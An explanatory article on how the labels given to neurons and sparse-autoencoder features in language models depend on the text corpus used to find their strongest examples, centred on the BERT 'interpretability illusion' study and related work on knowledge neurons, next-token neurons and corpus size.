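# How the labels given to neurons and features depend on the text used to find them

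## How a neuron or feature gets its label from examples

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers stand for. Much of the daily work is labelling small components of the model. A researcher picks one component, finds out which text makes it respond, and writes a short description, or label, such as "legal terms and court case references". Other people then use the label to search the model for a concept, steer its behaviour, or explain why it did something odd.

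Most labels for neurons and features come from examples. The researcher runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages on which the neuron or feature responds most strongly, and describes what they share. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no prior guess about what the neuron or feature does, but the label depends on the text the researcher chose. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) applied the method to the language model BERT and found that one neuron appeared to have a different meaning in each of three bodies of text.

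### Units and their activations

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for every token. In the version of BERT that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, each vector has 768 entries.

They use "neuron" to mean one entry of that vector. Other researchers reserve the word for the entries inside a layer's feed-forward block, the MLP, so neuron counts may differ between papers. A direction is a list of weights $v$, one per entry, and its value on a vector $h$ is the inner product $\langle h, v\rangle$, found by multiplying each entry of $h$ by its weight and adding the results. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

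A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions from the first model's vectors. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, write it in two lines:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mh + b)$$

$$\hat{h} = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

The first line computes a strength $c_i$ for each entry in the dictionary from the vector $h$; ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second line rebuilds the vector as a sum of the dictionary's directions $f_i$, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises the squared error between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ plus a penalty on the total of the strengths. The penalty drives most of the $c_i$ to zero, so the sum for each vector uses only a few directions. Each entry in the dictionary is an SAE feature, and $c_i$ is its activation.

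These dictionaries can be very large. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The SAEs contain over 30 million features in total, though the researchers expect many to overlap. They call the learned directions "latents" because "feature" might also mean a concept that the model itself represents, and nobody knows in advance whether the learned directions match those concepts.

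*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes neurons, directions and SAE features in a single framework. The differences between them rarely matter for labelling, so *unit* here means any of them. A unit's *activation* is the number it outputs on a given token or sentence.

Labelling is hard because a unit may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron in an image model that activates on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have no apparent property in common. One proposed cause is superposition. A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a model may need to represent far more concepts than that. If the concepts each appear rarely, the model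 can give them overlapping directions with little interference, and a single neuron then helps represent many concepts.

SAEs are meant to separate the overlapping concepts. They seem to help, but a single SAE feature can still combine several of them. One of the first five features that Cunningham and colleagues list has a label that covers the number 5 and, at lower activations, personal names and some nouns.

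### From a corpus to a label

The procedure starts with a *reference corpus*, the body of text to be searched. Cunningham and colleagues took the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and cut a 64-token fragment from each. They ran every fragment through the model and recorded a feature's activation on each token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. Then they kept the 20 fragments with the highest activations. They gave GPT-4 five of these, with the activation on each token, and it wrote a description of when the feature fires.

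The passages at the top of the sorted list are the unit's *exemplars*. Whoever reads them and writes the label is the explainer, which may be a person or a language model. With $D$ for the reference corpus and $a(x)$ for the unit's activation on a passage $x$, the selection is

$$E_k(D) = \text{the } k \text{ passages } x \in D \text{ with the largest } a(x)$$

and the label is whatever the explainer makes of them:

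$$\text{label} = \text{explainer}\big(E_k(D)\big)$$

The label therefore depends on the corpus as well as the unit. A passage that isn't in $D$ cannot become an exemplar, however strongly the unit would respond to it. The formula also returns $k$ passages from any corpus that has at least $k$, even if the corpus contains nothing about the unit's main subject.

A passage has many tokens, but ranking passages requires a single number $a(x)$ for each, so researchers must choose how to compute it. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the vector of a special token that BERT places at the start of each sentence. Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2021), in *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations*, averaged over all the tokens in the sentence. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues test a label, they take the highest value on any single token, because they consider one strong response enough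 to count. An average and a maximum can rank the same sentences differently. For example, a long sentence with a high value on only one token ranks high by the maximum but low by the average.

Researchers also differ on how many exemplars to show and whether to show only the strongest. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave their explainer, the open model Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 passages of 32 tokens each. When they used only the top passages, the labels were concise and specific. These labels described those passages accurately but missed much of the other text on which the feature was active. When they sampled evenly from each tenth of the activation range, some labels became too broad to mean anything. Random sampling from a wider set of activating passages produced labels that covered more of what the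 feature does but sometimes captured the strongest cases less well. Labeling a million features with their set-up costs about $200.

Whether a unit gets a label at all also depends on the corpus. Cunningham and colleagues skipped any feature whose activation varied within fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments. Paulo and colleagues searched 10 million tokens of the web corpus RedPajama-v2 for text that activated the features of one large Gemma 2 SAE, and on average 15% of the features in a layer never activated. The figure was 1% on the Pile, a public text collection that they regarded as closer to the SAE's training data. A researcher who used only RedPajama-v2 might have mistaken many working features for dead ones.

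Because labels depend on the corpus, a researcher with a particular question can choose a corpus that suits it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) studies features that respond to particular languages, so its reference corpus covers 15 languages. Labelling 540 features that way cost about $5, and scoring the labels another $45.

### From image networks to public directories

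The practice predates current language models. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace it to work on image networks in the mid-2010s, when researchers looked at the images or image patches that most strongly activated a given neuron and found that some neurons responded to particular objects. An alternative approach generates an artificial input that maximizes the neuron's activation. It has had less success with text. Oba and colleagues object that generated sentences take a lot of tuning and are hard for people to interpret, and they preferred sentences written by humans.

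Oba and colleagues studied BERT before language models took over the writing of labels. They fed in 82 million sentences from six corpora, including novels, Wikipedia, film reviews and tweets, and kept the 10,000 sentences that most strongly activated each of 9,216 neurons. Software then looked for repeated words and phrases, and the researchers named some of the neurons by hand, including a "Science neuron", an "Olympic neuron" and a "Social Media neuron". For the Social Media neuron, 82.2% of the strongest sentences came from social media, although tweets made up only about 2% of the text. That is decent evidence that the neuron responds more strongly to tweets than to the other five sources. It can't show how the neuron would respond to legal contracts or computer code, and Oba and colleagues note that the method finds a pattern only if it appears in the source text.

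*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write the labels, and OpenAI published them for all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. The paper also introduced a way to score a label by having a language model predict the unit's activations from the label alone. SAEs followed soon afterwards with dictionaries too large to read by hand, and automated labelling became the normal way to interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe selecting examples by strongest activation as the common method in automated pipelines. In August 2026, *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still described explanations of SAE features as based mainly on observed behaviour, and proposed its own method as an alternative.

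Many people now find these labels in a public directory, the best known of which is Neuronpedia. It began as a game in which volunteers wrote explanations of neurons, and it gathered more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 it dropped the game and became a research platform. It now holds over five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata, and its search covers 50 million units. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists a further 8.6 million MLP neurons from 10 models. Researchers also use its existing labels in their own work. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, for example, used its descriptions as their standard example of the method, after checking a sample against labels they had generated themselves.

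A Neuronpedia page shows a unit's label, the method and model that produced it, and a panel of settings. On one page, for a feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, GPT-4o mini wrote the label "URLs and web-related content". According to its settings, the page draws on 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. This is roughly a thousandth of the 4 billion tokens on which Lieberum and colleagues trained the SAE.

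A label can depend on the labelling method as well as the corpus. Another Neuronpedia page shows two labels for one unit, both by the same explainer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. One is "hyperlinks to data files and image labels and captions" and the other is "code/website content", and they differ because of the labelling method.

### Three corpora that are easy to confuse

Behind a labelled SAE feature there are up to three bodies of text. The SAE learned its dictionary from a training corpus, which determines what features exist. Someone searched a reference corpus for exemplars, and this is the $D$ of the formula. If the label has a score, there is also the text on which someone tested it. Published work combines the first two in various ways:

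| Labels | Text that trained the SAE | Text searched for exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, Pythia models | the Pile | OpenWebText |
| Paulo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | RedPajama-v2 | RedPajama-v2 |
| Neuronpedia, Pythia-70M | the Pile, without duplicates | the Pile, without copyrighted parts |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | text like the pretraining data of Gemma 1 | the Pile, without copyrighted parts |
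| Neuronpedia, Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama | SlimPajama |

The settings panel on the page for the Gemma row lists the Pile twice, once for the page's own examples and once in the field that describes the SAE on other pages. Lieberum and colleagues, who trained the SAE, say they used text from the same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining data, and their account is more reliable than the panel. Neuronpedia also doesn't use a single reference corpus for all its examples. It draws those for an older set of Gemma features from OpenWebText.

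The text used to score a label usually gets the least attention. Cunningham and colleagues tested each label on another five strongly activating fragments and five random ones. These were new to the explainer, but they came from the same 50,000 OpenWebText fragments as the exemplars, so a label that fits only OpenWebText could still score well.

### One invented unit, two corpora

In this made-up example, a researcher wants to label a unit from the three passages that activate it most strongly. The researcher has two corpora, one of questions from a question-and-answer site and one of sentences from novels.

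| Corpus | Passage | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | How long can I leave bread dough to rise overnight? | 9.2 |
| Questions | Can pizza dough sit on the counter for a day? | 8.9 |
| Questions | Should dough rest before or after I shape it? | 8.7 |
| Novels | She kept his dinner warm until the clock struck ten. | 9.0 |
| Novels | He stood at the gate long after the last train had gone. | 8.8 |
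| Novels | They sat in the dark car and watched her window. | 8.5 |

A sensible explainer would label the unit "questions about resting dough" from the questions and "a character waits for someone" from the novels. Both labels describe their exemplars well, and the activations are about equally high in the two corpora, so they are no reason to prefer one label over the other. We can't tell from six passages whether the unit responds to waiting in general or is polysemantic and responds separately to dough and to lonely people.

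Pooling the two corpora doesn't settle the label either. The three strongest passages overall are the overnight bread dough, the dinner kept warm and the pizza dough on the counter. From those, the explainer would probably write "food that someone has left standing".

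## One BERT model, four corpora and different labels for the same neuron

BERT contains a real neuron much like the invented one about dough and waiting. Bolukbasi and colleagues read the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the model's final layer. Those from the website Quora were questions about song titles, those from Wikipedia described historical events with dates, and those from novels were about taking objects out of containers. A researcher who had only the Quora questions would have labelled the neuron "song titles" and had no reason to doubt the label.

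They called this an interpretability illusion because the exemplars from one corpus share a clear pattern that disappears or changes when the corpus changes. Searching the model's training text, a common remedy, wouldn't necessarily have helped. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of novels, and two of the neuron's three patterns come from those kinds of text. Someone who searched only the Wikipedia text or only the novels would have missed the pattern in the other.

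### How the experiment worked

Bolukbasi and colleagues used the base version of BERT that ignores capital letters, without fine-tuning it (training it further on a particular task). They gave it 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia, novels, and a question-answering benchmark built from Wikipedia passages. For each sentence they kept the final-layer vector of the special start token, which doesn't stand for any word. Neuron 221 is one entry in this vector. BERT uses the vector during training to judge whether two passages belong together, and researchers often treat it as a summary of the whole sentence.

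They then took the ten sentences with the highest activations in each corpus. The corpora average about 156,000 sentences, so these ten are roughly one sentence in 15,600.

Two annotators read sets of ten sentences and judged whether each set had a pattern, meaning a property its sentences shared. Some sets contained the sentences with the highest activations for a neuron, some contained those with the highest activations for a random direction, and some contained sentences picked at random. The annotators knew which corpus each set came from, but not which kind of set it was. Knowing the corpus may have influenced the descriptions they wrote, but it didn't reveal whether the sentences had been chosen by activation or at random.

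The sets of random sentences serve as a control, because people can find a pattern in almost anything. If the annotators had also seen patterns in most of those sets, their judgements about the neurons would have been unreliable.

### Random directions looked just as meaningful

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 61–91% |
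| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 66–91% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 5–31% |

The intervals use the standard Wilson method on the published percentages and treat every set as independent. Each set seems to come from a single corpus, so the 25 sets for neurons probably cover fewer than 25 different neurons.

The annotators found an average of about 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. The average would have been one if all the corpora had produced the same pattern, and four if each had produced a different one. Some overlap is expected, since two of the corpora draw on Wikipedia. The count also depends on judgement, because someone has to decide whether "historical events" and "sentences that begin with a date" are one pattern or two. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey of work on BERT and related models, concludes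 from the result that what a neuron seems to encode depends on the idiosyncrasies of the dataset.

A random direction combines neurons using weights set by chance, and there is no reason to think that BERT uses that particular combination for anything. Yet the sentences that activated a random direction most strongly shared a pattern about as often as those that activated a neuron most strongly. A visible pattern is therefore not evidence that a neuron is a special unit in the model, and the 80% figure is weak evidence that most of BERT's neurons represent recognisable concepts. If a researcher labelled a few thousand random directions, the labels would probably look about as convincing as those for neurons.

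The annotators rarely saw a pattern in random sentences, so the patterns they saw in the sentences selected for each neuron or random direction must reflect real similarities. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace these similarities to the geometry of BERT's vectors and to the narrow range of sentences in any common corpus. It is a mistake to treat them as facts about the neuron.

The experiment used too few sets to show that neurons and random directions are equally easy to read. These counts would fit a true gap of about 20 percentage points in favor of either one.

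Something close to a tie is what theory would predict, because each layer of BERT adds its output to the vector it receives, and little in the mathematics distinguishes one entry of that running vector from any other direction. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that, contrary to this expectation, individual entries do have some special significance in transformers, the family of models that includes BERT. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales the updates to each entry separately. Neurons of this kind may therefore be special in some measurable way, even if reading the ten sentences that activate them most strongly doesn't reveal it.

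MLP neurons differ because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, which favors computations that use them individually. The tie with random directions may therefore not extend to MLP neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so a researcher tracing a computation through a model may not need an SAE to get a compact description. But sparsity doesn't make a neuron's label stable, because a neuron that takes part in only a few computations may still produce different exemplars in Wikipedia and in novels.

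### How far the result reaches

The annotation covered 87 sets of sentences from one layer of one model. Bolukbasi and colleagues also informally checked layers 2 and 7 and saw similar results.

The use of sentence vectors may matter more than the small sample. Labelling today mostly works token by token, so it can show that a feature activates on "court" and not on "the". A sentence vector summarises the whole sentence without that detail, and a single entry may mix topic, grammar and style in a way that an entry for one word wouldn't. The illusion may therefore be stronger in sentence vectors than in token-level units, but this is only a guess until someone measures both.

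Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, provide some evidence about token-level neurons in the same version of BERT. They sampled 77 neurons from each of the 12 layers, 924 in total, and measured each neuron's activation at the position of an ordinary word. They constructed an input for each neuron instead of searching a corpus for one. They started with a random input and adjusted it 5,000 times, each time in the direction that raised the neuron's activation. They also tried every word in BERT's vocabulary to see which activated the neuron most.

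The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best real words. For 99.7% of the neurons, the word closest to the optimised input was not the word that activated the neuron most. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons don't represent clear-cut units of language such as words. They had to optimise an input for 250 to 450 neurons together before it came close to a real word.

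The 3% figure is less damaging to labels than it sounds, because the optimised inputs lie in a part of the input space that real words don't occupy, so a neuron never receives anything like them in normal use. The study also presented the real words alone, whereas a neuron normally receives them in sentences. The study does suggest that neurons outside BERT's final layer and sentence vector are also hard to name. It can't show whether a neuron's label changes from one corpus to another, because it has no corpora to compare.

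### Neurons that seem to store a single fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) published *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* in the same month as the BERT study, and their findings seemed to conflict with it. They reported that a handful of MLP neurons in BERT express a particular fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. If a neuron responds only to one fact, its exemplars should concern that fact in any corpus that mentions it.

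Their method starts from the fact and looks for the neurons. They gave BERT a sentence such as "The capital of Ireland is" with the answer left blank, and examined the MLP neurons at the blank. For each neuron they raised the activation $w$ from zero to its actual value $\bar{w}$ and added up the effect on $P$, the probability of the correct answer:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

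When one neuron is varied alone, the integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the probability that the neuron adds to the correct answer. Repeating the calculation for several wordings of the same fact and keeping the neurons that scored highly on most of them left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These effects are partly a result of the method, which selects neurons for their effect on the answer. A more informative comparison is with neurons that Dai and colleagues picked only for their high activations on the sentence. Setting those to zero lowered the probability by only 1.5%, so high activation alone was a poor guide to which neurons mattered for the answer.

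Some of the neurons also seem not to be specific to a single fact. Two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts about different relations shared 0.09. A neuron shared by the facts about Dublin and Paris would need a label such as "capital cities".

Dai and colleagues collected passages with the Bing search engine to see what text activates the neurons. The average activation was 0.485 on passages that named both halves of the fact, 0.019 on passages that named only the first half, and −0.018 on random ones. The passage that most activated the two neurons linked to Dublin described a trip to "the capital and largest city of Ireland". The passage that activated them least mentioned Dublin and Ireland without saying that Dublin is the capital.

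Dai and colleagues took the strongest and weakest passages only from text that already names both Ireland and Dublin, and they collected at most ten such passages per fact. In effect, they used a tiny reference corpus built around the label they expected, so the label may not be as clean, or hold as well on ordinary web text, as it appears.

One commenter made a similar objection in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, a 2021 forum discussion with the same title as the paper. The commenter argued that neurons selected because they respond to Azerbaijan, Baku and "capital" together will unsurprisingly respond less when "capital" is missing. The commenter also saw nothing to rule out these neurons doing many other things. Switching off a fact's neurons had lowered the probability of other correct answers by 0.4%, which the commenter thought was a large effect for about 0.02% of the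 neurons.

The neurons' average activation on the random passages was close to zero, which answers part of this objection. But a neuron can have an average near zero and still respond very strongly to a few rare sentences, and those are the sentences that become exemplars. For example, a neuron that responds to Irish geography and also to one unusual kind of sentence in novels could produce the same averages.

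Another participant in the discussion compared the two papers and listed four possible reasons for the apparent disagreement, starting with the most plausible. Knowledge neurons may be more specialised than the average neuron. The fill-in-the-blank sentences, unlike ordinary corpora, isolate one relation at a time, which may help to find specialised neurons. The method of selecting neurons and the choice of layer may also matter.

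The two papers also studied different units, so both results could easily be true. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied entries of a sentence vector, whereas Dai and colleagues studied MLP neurons at the position of a missing word, chosen for their effect on the answer. A direct test would search Quora, Wikipedia and novels separately for the sentences that most activate the two Dublin neurons. If sentences about Dublin's status as a capital ranked highest in every corpus that contained them, and no unrelated sentences activated the neurons as strongly in the other corpora, the label would hold across corpora, unlike the labels given to neuron 221.

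### Next-token neurons and a mixed corpus

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that their own work may avoid the illusion. They study GPT-2 and Pythia, which generate text one token at a time, and focus on MLP neurons that help to predict one particular token. They find these next-token neurons from the model's weights, with the score

$$s_i = \max_t\, \langle w^i_{\text{out}}, e^t\rangle$$

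Here $w^i_{\text{out}}$ is the vector that neuron $i$ adds to the model's running vector when it is active, and $e^t$ is the model's vector for token $t$. A high score means that the neuron's output closely matches one token, and the neuron is named after that token. For example, the "go" neuron is one whose output matches the token "go".

Neo and colleagues give two reasons why the illusion may not apply. A next-token neuron is more likely to behave consistently, because it should help to predict its token whatever the context. They also searched 10,000 passages from the Pile, which mixes code, books, academic writing and other sources, and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly. Each of the 50 sets they checked included passages from more than one part of the Pile, and the median was four parts.

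The first reason is sound, but it applies to labels taken from the weights, such as "go", which don't change with the corpus. A description of the text that activates the neuron still depends on which text the researcher searches. Neo and colleagues' "number" neuron is an example. One attention head, a part of the model that carries information between tokens, activates the neuron in phrases such as "peaked at number one", and another activates it in phrases such as "mobile number" and "passport number". Given articles about the pop charts, an explainer would probably label the neuron "chart positions", and given a collection of application forms, it would probably choose "identification numbers". Each label would accurately describe its exemplars, but the neuron would be helping to predict the same word in both cases.

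The mixed corpus gives weaker protection. A pattern that appears in four kinds of text is less likely to be a quirk of one of them, which is an advantage over searching Quora alone. But a single ranking over mixed text returns only the passages that activate the neuron most strongly overall. If a neuron responds very strongly to one pattern and a little less strongly to another, the second may never reach the top 20, even if it would fill the top results in a search of a different corpus. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum only in certain contexts, and they leave the neuron's weaker activations to future work. Their count of sources also doesn't show whether searching each part of the Pile separately would produce the same labels.

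### No direct replication

Bolukbasi and colleagues called for replications, but nobody appears to have published a direct one. A direct replication would involve searching several corpora separately for the same units, including random directions for comparison, and hiding from the annotators which sets are random. Other language models and units read at individual tokens also appear to be untested in this way. Oba and colleagues used six corpora with BERT, but they pooled them before ranking the sentences. Later work on SAE features provides related evidence by measuring how scores change with the corpus, but it does not repeat the experiment.

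The random-direction comparison would be especially useful for token-level units, because it would show how much of a label's apparent meaning comes from the unit. It would also take much less human work now than in 2021, because a language model could write the descriptions and people would only need to check a sample. The BERT result is good evidence that a label can change completely with the corpus, but without such a study we can't tell how often this happens in current models.

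## Why the strongest examples change with the corpus

Bolukbasi and colleagues kept neuron 221's weights the same in every search and changed only the sentences. They attribute the change in the neuron's apparent meaning to how BERT arranges sentences in its vector space and to the people who read the results. Corpus size also matters, because a small corpus may not contain a unit's rarest triggers. Training an SAE on a different corpus can produce different features, so two labels may disagree because they describe different units.

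### Each corpus fills its own region of the space

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether their four corpora lie in different parts of BERT's 768-dimensional space. They trained a linear classifier to predict which corpus a sentence came from, using weighted sums of the entries in the sentence's vector. The classifier was highly accurate, and a two-dimensional map of the vectors also showed a distinct cluster for each corpus.

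Searching a corpus for a neuron's highest activations finds the text that lies farthest in one direction within the region the corpus covers. This is roughly like looking for the easternmost villages in a country. Spain's are on the island of Menorca, and Norway's are in the Arctic, near the Russian border. These places have little in common, and someone who saw only the Spanish villages might conclude that "east" means "Mediterranean island".

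For each neuron and each pair of corpora, the researchers also checked whether the range of the ten highest activations in one corpus overlapped with the range in the other. The ranges overlapped in 38% of cases. In those cases, the top sentences from both corpora activate the neuron about equally strongly, so the activations give little reason to prefer one pattern to the other.

In the remaining 62%, all ten sentences from one corpus rank above all ten from the other, so searching both corpora together would show only one of the two patterns.

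Separate regions explain why the patterns differ between corpora, but not why there is a pattern at all, especially for a random direction.

### Nearby sentences resemble each other

BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. If the ten sentences furthest along some direction are also close to each other, they will tend to share a subject or a style, whatever the direction is. What they have in common may therefore come from their closeness rather than from the direction.

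The ten sentences needn't be neighbours, though. Two sentences can have the same high value on one direction and differ on everything else. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore devised a *locality score* to measure how neighbourly the sentences are. For each direction they computed the inner product of every pair of its top ten sentences. They also computed the inner products between each of these sentences and its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. Each set of values gives a histogram, and the score measures how far the two histograms overlap:

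$$L = \frac{\sum_i \min(p_i, q_i)}{\sum_i \max(p_i, q_i)}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the heights of bar $i$ in the two histograms. The score is 1 if the histograms are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. A high score means the top ten sentences are about as close to one another as each is to its nearest neighbours.

The average score was 0.026 for directions in which the annotators had seen a pattern and 0.010 for the others. A gap that large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0004), and it supports the idea that the patterns come from clusters of similar sentences.

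But the support is modest, because both averages are near the bottom of the scale and the scores vary a lot between corpora. Directions with a pattern averaged 0.012 on the Quora questions, lower than the 0.016 for directions without one on Wikipedia. The gap was also less certain in the two corpora drawn from Wikipedia (p = 0.064 and 0.090) than in the Quora questions and the novels. A high score also doesn't prove that a pattern is merely local, because a direction with a stable meaning could lead to a cluster of similar sentences too. Bolukbasi and colleagues can rule this out only for directions whose pattern changes between corpora.

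Unusual sentences also affect which examples are strongest. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens. One question, about the meaning of a line in a Dr. Dre song, was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. Another, asking for songs similar to one by Noel Gallagher, was in 40. This makes the Quora label for neuron 221, "song titles", look even less informative. Questions with quoted titles or lyrics seem to lie at the edge of the Quora region, so they would rank high along many different directions.

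The illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1% of sentences, and also when they left out the most distant 10%, so these outliers don't fully explain it.

More recent evidence from SAEs is mixed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts held at or near random starting values. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random one. The labels for that version's features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE of the same design. The score is the proportion of passages for which a language model, given only the label, correctly judged whether the feature was active.

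This resembles the tie between neurons and random directions in BERT, except that training could still adjust the encoder, the part of the SAE that determines which text activates each feature. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. That version is closer to a random direction in BERT, and most of its labels were much less accurate. The test was also harder, because a label had to fit passages that activated the feature weakly as well as strongly. A random direction may well have ten similar-looking exemplars but no short description that fits the rest of its activations.

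### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Clusters and directions are different ways for a model to represent a concept, and Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three cases. A *global concept* has a direction that works everywhere. If mathematics is a global concept, moving along its direction from any starting point leads to more and more sentences about mathematics. A *dataset-level concept* has a direction that works only in the region that a particular corpus occupies. If mathematics is a *local concept*, sentences about it may cluster in one or more parts of the space, but they don't become steadily more common along any direction.

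The top ten sentences are a poor guide to whether a concept is local or global. Judging by the locality scores, a local concept can fill all ten places. A global concept can also go unnoticed. For example, if a direction combines ten global concepts and each sentence in the corpus expresses just one of them, the top ten might contain one sentence for each concept, and a reader would see no pattern.

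The researchers looked for global concepts across the whole range of activations, using the frequency of a single token as a simpler stand-in for a concept. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus's sentences by activation and divided them into five equal groups. They then counted how often a token appeared in each group and checked whether the counts only rose or only fell from the lowest group to the highest. They did this for the 915 tokens that occur at least 100 times in each corpus, which makes about 700,000 neuron-token pairs.

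| Corpora in which the token's frequency had to rise or fall steadily | Share of neuron-token pairs |
|---|---|
| One | 23–30%, depending on the corpus |
| Two | 7–11% |
| Three | 3–4% |
| All four | 1.9% |

Only about one in twelve to one in sixteen of the relationships that hold in a given corpus hold in all four corpora. So if a token becomes steadily more common as a neuron's activation rises in the Quora questions, the same is probably not true of English in general.

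The 1.9% that carry over are still far more than chance would produce. Five different counts can fall in 120 orders, and two of these are steadily rising or falling, so a token unrelated to the neuron would pass in a single corpus about 1.7% of the time, compared with the observed 23–30%. The 1.9% should be compared with the chance of passing in four corpora, which is $(1/60)^4$, or about one in 13 million.

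BERT does seem to have some global directions. For roughly five-sixths of the pairs that passed in all four corpora, the token rose in every corpus or fell in every corpus. If the direction of change in each corpus were independent of the others, we would expect this for only one-eighth of the pairs, or one-quarter if we count the two Wikipedia-based corpora as one.

These directions may reflect grammar or style more than the subject matter a labeller hopes to find. The tokens that most often changed steadily were a quotation mark, "can", "is", "are" and "was", and "god" was the only obviously topical word in the top twenty. However, the test favours common words. A token that occurs 100 times averages only 20 occurrences per group, so random variation could easily put two groups in the wrong order. The true share of global relationships may therefore be higher than 1.9%, particularly for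 rarer and more topical words.

### Patterns that readers supply

People can also see patterns that aren't there. Six people annotated the sentences for BERT, two to each set, and they differed widely in how readily they found patterns. One reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets (a set could have more than one).

A second annotator made a large difference for the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Both annotators saw a pattern in only 14% of these sets, and just one of them did in another 38%, so a single annotator would on average have seen a pattern in about a third. The annotators disagreed about only 8% of the sets for neurons and 18% of the sets for random directions.

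The patterns that annotators found in random sets were also weaker, covering about five of the ten sentences, compared with nearly seven for neurons and random directions. The annotators' tendency to find patterns in unrelated sentences therefore explains only a small part of the illusion. But even the stronger patterns left out about three sentences in ten, and a short label doesn't show those exceptions.

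### Rare triggers and the size of the corpus

Two samples of the same kind of text can also give a unit different strongest examples if one sample is much larger than the other. This matters most for polysemantic units, which appear to be common. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) counted the distinct concepts that activate MLP neurons in three current open models and found averages of about two to five per neuron, depending on the model. The exact numbers are debatable because the counts came from language models and a clustering algorithm.

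In this example with invented numbers, a unit has two unrelated triggers. Trigger A gives an activation of 9 and occurs once per million tokens. Trigger B gives an activation of 6 and occurs once per ten thousand tokens.

| Tokens searched | Expected occurrences of A | Expected occurrences of B | Typical top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10 | All B |
| 1 million | 1 | 100 | One A, nine B |
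| 5 million | 5 | 500 | Five A, five B |
| 10 million | 10 | 1,000 | Nearly all A |
| 100 million | 100 | 10,000 | All A |

An explainer working from 100,000 tokens would describe B and miss A, while one working from 100 million would describe A. B is a hundred times more common than A in every row, so it causes about 99% of the unit's firings whatever the corpus size. A researcher with the larger corpus would therefore have a label that covers only the strongest 1% of firings.

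More generally, a trigger that occurs at rate $p$ per token appears about $pN$ times in a corpus of $N$ tokens. The strongest trigger fills a top-$k$ list once $pN$ is larger than $k$. For A to fill a top-ten list, the corpus needs about 10 million tokens. The rate also depends on the kind of text. If A were a contract phrase that occurred once per thousand tokens in legal documents, 10,000 tokens of legal text would be enough.

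Real reference corpora are often about the size at which the exemplars in this example switch. The Neuronpedia page for the Gemma feature described earlier draws on about 4.7 million tokens, and Paulo and colleagues searched 10 million. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each corpus, or 320,000 tokens. A sample of that size would have about a 27% chance of containing A at least once. If two researchers drew such samples from the same source, one might see A at the top of the list while the other never saw it.

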